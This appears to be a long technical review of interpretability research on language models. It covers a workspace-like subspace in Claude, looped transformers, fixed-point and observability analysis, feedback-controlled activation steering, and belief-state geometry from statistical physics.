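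Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test of whether the J-space helps connect events across a gap. In animals, learning that one stimulus predicts another seems to require conscious access only when a pause separates them. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last ("violin" always leads to "river"), with a variable number of other words in between. Early results indicate that ablating the J-space harms prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent.

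The differences they stress are mainly in hardware and timing. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Loops between brain areas sustain activity in the human workspace, even at rest. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass and is idle until it receives input. Its successive layers, and the text it generates and then takes back as input, may partly make up for this. Claude can also access any earlier token directly, so it has less need to keep information active.

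### Whether it is one workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, have reservations about the word "workspace". In their invited commentary on the study, they separate three claims. The weakest is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with common mechanisms controlling what enters the stream and what the stream affects. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, connecting specialised modules and sending the same information to all of them.

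Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong. They see some evidence for the second but are not convinced. For example, arithmetic and creative writing might use separate sets of accessible representations that hardly influence each other. The lens would pick up both sets, because both make certain words more likely later. Gurnee and colleagues report that MLP blocks amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and treat this as a sign of broadcasting. But the lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so it isn't surprising that they have large effects inside the network too.

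The capacity estimate has a similar problem, because the lens would miss any concepts in a real workspace that have no single token. Nobody has yet explained what lets a representation into the J-space, and an explanation would probably help most in settling whether there is one stream. On the third claim, the study acknowledges that it offers no evidence of separate modules. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the name, but a reader who knows the theory could easily take it to mean more than the experiments support.

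### Networks with loops

If the brain's workspace depends on recurrent activity, looped networks are an obvious place to look for a workspace. In September, Wang and Reid repeated the tests on two transformers that use the same layers several times (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026). Ouro-2.6B passes its state through 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, 16 times in these experiments, and receives the input again at each repetition. Wang and Reid used an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, for comparison.

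| Test | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped word among the five likeliest answers | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Planted word reported | None | 31% ranked first | None of 97 |
| One swap changes answers to different questions | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Swapping an unstated middle step changes the answer | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Share of the mixing range needed to switch concepts | 0.10 | 0.55 | No switch found |

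Wang and Reid conclude that both looped models have a workspace. That conclusion seems too strong for Huginn, which fails several of the tests, although it also answers few of the underlying questions correctly without any intervention (28% of those with a middle step). Ouro was trained to keep its state readable as words at the end of every loop, which may be why only Ouro could report planted words. The table can't isolate the effect of looping because it includes only one model of each kind, and the models differ in size and training.

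The interventions on Ouro are more revealing and resemble the mouse experiment. Swapping a concept in the second loop alone changed the answer in 21% of trials, and keeping the swap in place through all the remaining loops changed it in 38%. When the swap failed, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 at the end of the second loop and then sank to 44, while the original returned to first place because later loops recomputed it from the text.

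The result also depended on how much the researchers removed. Deleting a single concept's direction in the second loop left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but deleting ten directions left only 6 unchanged. A researcher who had tried only the first ablation would have concluded that the second loop's workspace does nothing.

An answer that appeared in Huginn by the second or third repetition remained readable through all 16 because Huginn was computing it afresh each time. This differs from the self-sustaining activity that Dehaene and Naccache describe in the brain. When Wang and Reid replaced the input that Huginn receives at each repetition, the output switched to the new input's answer in all 30 cases, even when they made the change after 12 repetitions. The old answer faded within about two repetitions.

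The study also casts doubt on the capacity figures. By the original criterion, Qwen held 0.7 words from a list, Ouro 2.4 and Huginn 1.8. A different way of reading the same activations gave 2.0, 4.9 and 3.6. Wang and Reid compare these with Claude's 25, but that number counts lens vectors, not words from a list. They think their own figures reflect the limits of the instrument rather than of the models' memory, and the same caution should apply to Claude's.

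## The case for methods from dynamical systems and control engineering

When Wang and Reid changed the input to the looped model Huginn, the old answer faded within about two repetitions. To a control engineer, that looks like a stable system following its input. The natural next questions are where the state settles, how fast, and whether the outputs reveal it. Supporters of this approach would ask the same of any network that carries a state forward, meaning one that follows a rule of the form

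$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(h_t),$$

with hidden state $h$, input $x$ and output $y$. A probe describes one value of $h$, whereas the mechanism lies in the rule that turns each state into the next.

A "step" is one input symbol in a recurrent network and one pass through the repeated layers in a looped model. In an ordinary transformer, it can be one layer or one token. Many of the methods assume that $F$ is the same at every step, which is not true when the steps are layers with different weights.

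### Turning a recurrent network into an automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. An automaton that accepts only strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in zero, one or two 0s, and the fourth records that three in a row have already appeared. In 1992, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify strings by rules of this kind and extracted automata from the networks' hidden states (*Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*). Barez and colleagues count this work as early mechanistic interpretability.

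To extract an automaton from a recurrent network, Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the range of each of the $N$ hidden neurons into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into $q^N$ cells. From the starting state, they feed in a 0 and a 1 separately and note which cell the network lands in each time. Each input adds a transition to the automaton. If it leads to a new cell, that cell becomes a state, and they try both symbols from there too. Once every state has a transition for both symbols, a standard algorithm merges states that behave identically. In their worked example, two neurons and $q = 3$ give nine cells, of which the network reaches six. The final automaton accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

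The extracted automaton depends on $q$. Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata from a single network by setting $q$ to 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. They recommend the smallest $q$ that gives an automaton consistent with the training data. To test this rule, they trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state automaton, then tested the networks and the extracted automata on new strings of length 1,000. The automata chosen by the rule misclassified 0.02% of the new strings, compared with 4.59% for the networks and 4.41% for the other automata that fitted the training data.

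An extracted automaton that is right where the network is wrong describes the language better than it describes the network. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles attribute such errors to instability in the network's version of the automaton's states, which worsens on long strings. The extracted automaton has no such instability, so it is useful for finding the rule behind the data but misleading as a predictor of the network's mistakes. Omlin and Giles show that the instability is avoidable in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They give a way to set a network's weights by hand and prove that the resulting network accepts the same language as a given automaton.

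### Finding the points where the state stands still

In fixed-point analysis, researchers look for states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. A state $h$ is a fixed point of the update rule $F$ if $F(h) = h$. The update rule determines where these points are, whereas cutting the state space into equal cells is arbitrary.

A single neuron with the update $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. Near 0 the slope of the update is 2, so a small deviation doubles at each step and the state moves away. Near ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.017 in one step. The neuron can therefore store one bit, as +0.96 or −0.96, and 0 is the boundary between the two.

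Running a network until it stops finds only the stable points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find the unstable ones as well by minimising a measure of speed. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the version for networks that update in steps:

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h) - h \rVert^2.$$

This $q$, unrelated to the number of intervals above, is zero only at a fixed point $h^*$. Close to one, a small deviation $\delta$ follows $\delta_{t+1} \approx J\delta_t$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $h^*$. Along an eigenvector of $J$, each step multiplies the deviation by the eigenvalue, so it shrinks if the eigenvalue's size is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A point where every direction shrinks is an attractor. A saddle has some directions that shrink and some that grow. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks ran in continuous time, where the sign of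 the eigenvalue's real part plays this role.)

Sussillo and Barak's main example is a network of 1,000 units that remembers three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold that value until the input's next pulse. They started the minimisation from 600 states along the network's usual paths and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, each storing one combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. To see what the saddles do, they took a pulse that flips one bit and raised its strength from zero towards the full value. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory, so the saddles mark the boundaries between memories.

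The two remaining fixed points each had four unstable directions and no obvious function. Nobody had designed the network, so there was no reason to expect every fixed point to have one.

A network may also work without exact fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires remembering two continuous values. The network formed a two-dimensional sheet of very slow points, along which its state drifts too slowly to matter during the task. They then replaced the network with linear approximations around these points. The replacement stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and moved the previous one into the older slot with an error of 0.074.

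Researchers disagree about how far such a result generalises. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites evidence that networks trained on the same task end up with the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. But *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) found that networks trained on a one-bit version of the memory task could hold a value either at a fixed point or in a sustained oscillation. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) compared small memory networks with an idealised grid of fixed points. The networks it checked had all the memory states, but before simplification they had only 37% of the expected saddles on the two-bit task and 28% on the three-bit task. The task requires the memory states, but networks can apparently arrange the boundaries between them in many ways.

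### What outputs reveal about a hidden state

Engineers often can't see inside the machine they control. They call a system observable if its outputs over time, together with its known inputs and rules, determine its hidden state.

In the two-input network from the earlier sections, the hidden state is $h = (s, d)$ and the output is $y = Ch$ with $C = (2, 0)$. An output of 14 gives $s = 7$ and leaves $d$ completely open. Now suppose that the state goes on to evolve by

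$$h_{t+1} = Ah_t, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that each step adds $d$ to $s$. The state (7, −1) becomes (6, −1), and the next output is 12. The two outputs are $2s$ and $2(s+d)$, so $d = (12 - 14)/2 = -1$. The general test for a linear system with $n$ state variables stacks the rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ and checks whether the rank is $n$. Here the matrix is

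$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2, so the outputs determine the whole state. If $A$ left the state unchanged, both rows would be (2, 0), the rank would be 1, and no number of outputs would ever reveal $d$. A probe could still read it from the activations.

Controllability is the counterpart of observability for inputs. A system is controllable if an input that acts on part of the state can bring the whole state to any chosen value. For a two-variable system whose input enters through a column $B$, this is possible exactly when the matrix with columns $B$ and $AB$ has rank 2. This network is observable from its output and controllable through $d$, which feeds into $s$ at the next step. It is not controllable through $s$, because nothing feeds into $d$.

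An observer estimates the state while the system runs. It predicts the next output, compares the prediction with the real one, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the error:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = A\hat h_t + L\,(y_t - C\hat h_t).$$

Suppose $L = (1, \tfrac{1}{2})$ and the first guess is (7, 0), which is wrong about $d$. The predicted and actual outputs are both 14, so the estimate stays at (7, 0). The next output is 12 instead of the predicted 14, an error of −2, which changes the estimate to (5, −1), the true state at the following step. A Kalman filter works the same way but sets $L$ according to how noisy the outputs and the system are.

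*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) builds such a filter into a language model's attention layer to help the model track changing facts. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) proposes running one on an existing model's activations, using the gap between the predicted and actual tokens as the error. Researchers in statistical physics look for similar running estimates that networks have learned by themselves, as the next section describes.

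### Whether language models are observable

Liu, Soatto and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024). They defined the state as the last $c$ tokens, where $c$ is the length of the context window. The standard rank test doesn't apply because its extension to nonlinear systems assumes a state that varies smoothly, and tokens are discrete.

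They prove that someone who sees only the model's outputs can reconstruct the last $t$ tokens of the state after $t$ steps, and the whole state after $c$ steps. The proof takes a few lines, since each output token becomes the newest part of the state. An observer who also knows the starting prompt knows the full state at every step. The theorem is correct but less informative than it seems, because the observer also needs the weights to recompute the activations from the text, and even then wouldn't know what the activations mean.

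Liu and colleagues prove a second theorem about models that feed a continuous vector, instead of a token, back into themselves. In some cases, the outputs of such models determine neither the starting state nor the current one. The theorem shows that models with this design can perform hidden computation, but not that any particular model does.

Their measurements concern a more ordinary case, the system prompt that a company adds and the user never sees. They gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 different hidden prompts of one token each and compared up to 100 tokens of output. About 35% of the hidden prompts led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text, and 20% did so for LLaMA. The user's input strongly affected how well the hidden prompts could be told apart, which never happens in a linear system. When they optimised an input to GPT-2 to distinguish 1,000 hidden prompts, the largest group that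 remained indistinguishable was 1% of the total. These are old models with tiny system prompts, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the method would still apply.

Classical tests fit some other designs better. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) point to state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token, so researchers can study their observability, controllability and stability directly.

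### Steering with feedback

Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the hidden state is, which engineers call open-loop control. A closed-loop controller measures the state first, so if the target for $s$ is 10, it adds 3 when $s$ is 7 and 1 when $s$ is 9.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that popular steering methods correspond to proportional controllers, whose correction is a fixed multiple of the error. Such controllers are known to settle short of their target when a constant disturbance opposes them. For example, if each layer lowers a feature by 1 and the controller adds back half the error, the feature settles 2 below its target, where the two effects cancel. Nguyen and colleagues add a term that accumulates past errors, which keeps growing until the gap closes, and another that responds to how fast the error is changing.

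Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that this method computes its corrections in advance, so it is effectively still open-loop. Their own controller treats the layers as time steps. At layer $k$ it measures how far the activation $z_k$ lies along a feature direction $v_k$, compares that with a target $\beta_k^*$, and adds

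$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The matrix $K_k$ adjusts the intervention to account for how later layers will change its effect. It comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that finds the best trade-off between reaching the target and keeping the intervention small. This method needs a linear model of each layer, so the researchers use Jacobians, which they compute once and reuse for every prompt.

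Reusing a layer's Jacobian across prompts is safe only if it hardly changes between them. In Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues took 50 Jacobians per layer and scored the similarity of their main directions from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. It was around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on one topic, so the linear model is least accurate in those layers.

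They also prove a bound on how far the steered activation can stray from the planned path:

$$\lVert \delta z_k \rVert \le \lVert \hat\Phi_{k,1} \rVert\,\lVert \delta z_1 \rVert + \sum_{i<k} \lVert \hat\Phi_{k,i+1} \rVert \Big( \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2} \lVert \delta z_i \rVert^2 \Big).$$

Here $\delta z_i$ is the deviation at layer $i$, and $\hat\Phi_{k,i}$ describes how much of that deviation remains at layer $k$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ arises because the planned path is an average that no single run follows, and $L_i$ measures how curved the layer is. The researchers had to estimate $L_i$ from sampled runs, and the resulting bound held in all ten runs they checked. The bound covers only activations, and no theorem connects reaching the target with writing inoffensive or truthful text, so the researchers relied on experiments to test that connection.

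The table compares ITI, an established steering method without feedback; a simple controller the researchers built, which uses feedback but no model of the layers; and their full method. The truthfulness score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Measure | Unsteered | ITI | Simple feedback | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
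| Toxic replies, Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.64% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Toxic replies, Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% | 1.62% | 0.28% | 0.22% |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 78.5 | 84.7 |
| MMLU during truthfulness steering, Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 75.4% |

In three of the four comparisons, most of the improvement over ITI comes from feedback alone. The full method clearly reduces Llama's toxicity further and makes Qwen clearly more truthful, but with the truthfulness gain, Qwen scores seven points lower on general knowledge.

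Feedback can also come from outside the network. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers models that control robots. Steering at a constant strength often stops the robot from finishing its task because it doesn't adapt as the situation changes. The paper instead measures a quantity such as height at every moment and adjusts the steering until that quantity reaches its target. This avoids the gap in Skifstad and colleagues' theorem because the controller measures the behaviour itself, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure honesty.

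Some targets may be unreachable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) predicts whether a steering attempt will work by comparing the model's hidden states with and without steering over the first few tokens. On concepts absent from its training data, the predictor scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It is a practical substitute for a controllability test, but it doesn't prove whether a target can be reached.

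### Models that reason without writing

Latent-reasoning models do some of their intermediate work in hidden states instead of text. They are the best case for using methods from dynamical systems and control engineering, because they bring back a state that the same rule updates repeatedly and leave researchers less written reasoning to read.

The repeated layers in looped models often settle into a steady cycle. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models for 128 repetitions on school mathematics problems. Three, including Huginn, quickly approached a cycle in which each layer returned to its own fixed point on every pass. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. They also prove that if the whole block of layers reaches a fixed point, every layer in it does too, and attention patterns must then stop changing. Researchers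 still have to measure whether a given model reaches a fixed point.

The design seems to matter more than what the model learns. In randomly initialised networks, Blayney and colleagues found that supplying the original input again at every repetition made most versions stable, and that every version without it was unstable. The rule $h_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}h_t + x$ shows why this helps. With $x = 3$, the state approaches 6 from any starting point, and if $x$ changes to 5, it approaches 10, halving the remaining distance at each step. This would explain why Huginn's answers switched so readily in Wang and Reid's experiment. A network like this has one attractor per input and forgets the previous input, unlike the three-bit network, which used its several attractors to remember old inputs.

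For three Llama-style models converted to loops after training, the multiplier that corresponds to ½ here was between 0.45 and 0.52. These values make convergence plausible but don't prove it, because the multiplier describes only the linear part of the update. The analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale their states.

Other researchers have seen states that circle or drift. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), this happens especially on tokens that need more computation, and two models with the same design and accuracy can differ in whether they settle. It is unclear whether the motion helps the model compute or is just slow, leftover movement. Blayney and colleagues found it to be rare. When it does happen, the answer can depend on when the loop stops. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) addresses this by predicting from the long-run distribution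 of states. For example, a state that alternates forever between 1 and 3 never settles, but its long-run average is 2.

A settled state is not evidence that a model reasons step by step. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little sign of such reasoning in Huginn's hidden states during arithmetic, and extra repetitions improved the model's mathematics scores only slightly.

Coconut and CODI feed their last hidden state back in as if it were the next token. Earlier studies reported that these "latent thoughts" explore several paths at once or hold intermediate sums. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model that received fixed learned tokens instead of the fed-back states. It showed the same signs of exploring several paths, so their presence is not evidence that the feedback produces them.

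Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts. On a task about following links in a graph, Coconut's accuracy barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic it fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's fell from 41.8% to 25.6%. A version of Coconut trained on a shuffled curriculum improved, from 30.8% to 39.1%. The same kind of hidden state can therefore be essential, unimportant or harmful. The thoughts that affected the answer also changed in a structured way from step to step, while those with little effect were often nearly static. This partly supports studying how a state changes, although the researchers needed interventions to discover which changes mattered.

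### Where the assumptions break down

Fixed-point analysis is reliable only if the search finds the relevant points and the linear approximation is accurate. The search starts from states that the researcher has sampled, so it can miss fixed points that the network approaches only on unusual inputs. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on problems that need many more dimensions.

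All of these methods become harder to use as networks grow. If each neuron's range is divided into three intervals, eight neurons give 6,561 cells, which a computer can search easily, but 4,096 neurons give $3^{4096}$. Extraction visits only the cells that the network reaches, but there is no reason to expect a language model to reach only a few. Linearising a model of that width requires matrices as large as those in the Jacobian lens.

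Passing a rank test can also mean little in practice. If the toy network's rule is changed so that each step adds only a thousandth of $d$ to $s$, the rank is still 2, but the outputs are now 14 and 13.998, which both round to 14.00 at two decimal places. Choosing a token discards far more information than this rounding does, because it reduces thousands of numbers to one item from a vocabulary.

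The hardest limit on applying these methods to ordinary transformers is the growing text. Each new token adds a position that all later ones can read, so the model never returns to an earlier state the way the three-bit network does. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) notes that once two runs choose different tokens, every later position attends to a different history. A tiny change in the hidden state can therefore have no effect for fifty tokens and then alter everything that follows. Skifstad and colleagues ignore the added text when they plan, and apply their controller again for each token. Their bound covers the path through the layers to one token, not the whole reply.

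## The case for methods from statistical physics

In control engineering, an observer continually estimates a machine's internal state from its outputs. A language model may need to make a similar estimate of whatever produced the text it is reading, such as the writer's mood or the stage an argument has reached. Supporters of methods from statistical physics want to calculate what such an estimate must look like inside a trained network before they measure the activations. With most of the methods in earlier sections, researchers start from the activations and try to interpret them. Predicting first makes it harder to fit an explanation to whatever the measurements show.

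Physicists do this with gases and magnets. The strategy depends on having a theory that is specific enough to be wrong.

### What a good predictor has to track

Suppose a process is always in one of two states, A or B. It emits a 0 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits a 1. After each symbol, there is a 10% chance that it switches state. A reader sees only the symbols. (These states belong to the source of the data, not to the network.)

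Before seeing anything, the reader gives state A a probability of 0.5. If the first symbol is a 0, the probability that the process was in A becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.818.$$

The process may since have switched, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.755. A second 0 raises this to 0.846. Researchers call such a probability over the process's states a belief, which implies nothing about awareness. For any number of states, the update is

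$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\eta$ is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting symbol $x$ and moving from each state to each other one. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new belief sums to 1.

Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The theory shows that an optimal predictor must distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures. Beliefs about the hidden state make this distinction. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol moves the point, and the points reached by all possible sequences can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. If a network tracks beliefs, that fractal might appear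 in its activations.

### The fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the predicted fractal in a small transformer they trained to predict sequences from Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols. For every input, they calculated the correct belief, which assigns a probability to each state. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to these three probabilities. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

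A linear map with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce the fractal even if the activations didn't encode it, so the researchers ran controls. The fractal was absent early in training and emerged gradually. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the target fractal but breaks its connection to the text, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

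Mess3 has a weakness as a test. Each belief corresponds to a different set of probabilities for the next symbol, so a network that predicts the next symbol well needs the same information whether or not it tracks beliefs. The researchers' other main process is more revealing. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Once a reader knows where a group of three starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit still matters because it helps determine the third.

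The process has 36 distinct beliefs, many with identical predictions for the next bit, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. No single layer represented all the beliefs well. The researchers recovered them only after combining the activations from every layer, so probing one layer at a time would have missed the result.

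The theory implies that the network must contain the information, but not that it must represent it linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs.

### How attention approximates the update

The update above works through a sequence one symbol at a time, each belief depending on the last, whereas attention processes all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, calculated what a single attention step could do instead. It can let every earlier symbol $z_s$ make its own correction to the starting belief $\pi$ and add the corrections together:

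$$\bar\eta = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big(\pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi\big).$$

Here $T^{|z_s}$ is the update for that symbol alone, $T^{d-s}$ accounts for possible switches since then, and $d$ is the current position. In the two-state example, the sum gives the correct value of 0.755 after a single 0. After two 0s it gives 0.958 when the correct value is 0.846, and after three it gives 1.121, which is too large to be a probability, because the sum adds an update for each 0 without accounting for the information the earlier ones already provided.

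The formula therefore predicts a fractal after the attention step that differs from the one at the end of the network, and Piotrowski and colleagues found both in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. The formula also predicts how quickly attention should fade with distance. For the version of Mess3 in their main example, each step back should multiply a symbol's weight by 0.55. The trained head followed this curve closely, and the vectors it copied also matched the predictions. This is a much more demanding test than finding a belief with a linear map, because the theory had to predict the intermediate error correctly as well as the final answer.

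### Keeping separate beliefs separate

Real text depends on many things, and a belief about all their combinations would have an enormous number of dimensions. For example, five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combined states, so a joint belief varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs vary in only two dimensions each, or ten in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, merged five such processes into one stream of tokens. Nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. By the same measure, five separate beliefs should need 10 dimensions, and a single joint belief should need 135. The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A wider network, with more than enough dimensions for the joint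 belief, gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Separate beliefs are no longer ideal then, because a token that looks very unlikely for one process has probably been replaced, and a good predictor should also discount what it implies about the other four. At every noise level, the network still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, it later expanded into more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. So transformers seem biased towards separate beliefs, even when these make their predictions somewhat less accurate, at least early in training.

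The proponents' main answer to the objection that their models are tiny comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues. They argue that the need to keep beliefs separate is even greater in a large model, because its residual stream could never hold a joint belief about everything that affects ordinary text. The argument is plausible, but it is only a reason to expect that separate subspaces for these beliefs exist. Researchers would still have to find the subspaces and work out what they represent.

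### Beliefs about ordinary text

One can describe any source of text as a process with hidden states if the number of states can be infinite. This makes the theory general but much less useful as a guide to measurement, because nobody can list the states behind English or calculate the correct belief about them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses learned features to search for belief-like shapes, but acknowledges that natural text has no correct labels to confirm them. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that a model's judgements about a concept such as happiness follow smooth paths as the model reads a story, but there is no correct path to compare them with.

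*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow et al., 2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a model already trained on ordinary text, long lists of random numbers. The model inferred their distribution after about 100 numbers. When the mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

The activations for different means lay on a curve. To move the model from a mean of 300 to 500, the researchers first added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The predictions moved to the right place but became far too spread out. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to its correct value. Such a curve is compatible with Shai and colleagues' finding that activations are linear in the probabilities, because the probabilities themselves trace a curve as the mean changes.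 But it means that steering a model in a straight line between two natural states may produce unnatural states along the way.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead added a known process to realistic text. Gemma-2-2B wrote about 100 million tokens while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions, arranged in an imaginary ring. At each token, the direction had a 5% chance of changing to a neighbouring one. A new model with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone.

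A linear map from the new model's activations explained 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs. It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a calculation that was given the ring and full access to Gemma. But a control model trained on text whose direction jumped at random to any of the other seven reached 41% and about 52% on the same two measures. So most of the result comes from recognising the eight styles, and only a small part from learning how they follow one another.

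The clearest sign of the ring was how the model arranged the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only text before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring direction couldn't create a ring by themselves. The true order fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control models it ranked about average. However, the circle accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages. This is good evidence that small transformers pick up a planted process from realistic text, but the process was much simpler than anything that governs real writing.

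### Measuring how a component responds to data

Spectroscopists learn about a molecule by shining light on it and recording what it absorbs. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*. They estimate how each attention head would respond to slightly more of some kind of text in the training data, and group heads that respond alike. They call this response a susceptibility, the physics term for how strongly a material responds to an external field.

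Their theory, singular learning theory, begins with the fact that many settings of the weights can compute the same function. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, halving the weights that produce the sum and changing the final multiplier from 2 to 4 leaves every output unchanged. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how much of this freedom a trained network has. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$.

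For example, if the loss is $u^2 + v^2$, the settings form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, $u$ and $v$ can cancel, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A lower coefficient means the data constrain the weights less.

To measure a response, Baker and colleagues consider a whole cloud of networks around the trained weights $w^*$, with probabilities

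$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $n$ is the number of examples, $\beta$ sets how strongly the cloud favours low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps it near $w^*$. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in loss when only the weights of component $C$ change. If a share $h$ of the data is replaced with other text, the susceptibility is

$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle \phi_C \rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \Delta L\big),$$

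where $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ is the average over the cloud and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old. The second equality is what makes the method practical. The new text would make networks that handle it badly less probable, so the researchers can calculate the response from the existing cloud without retraining anything.

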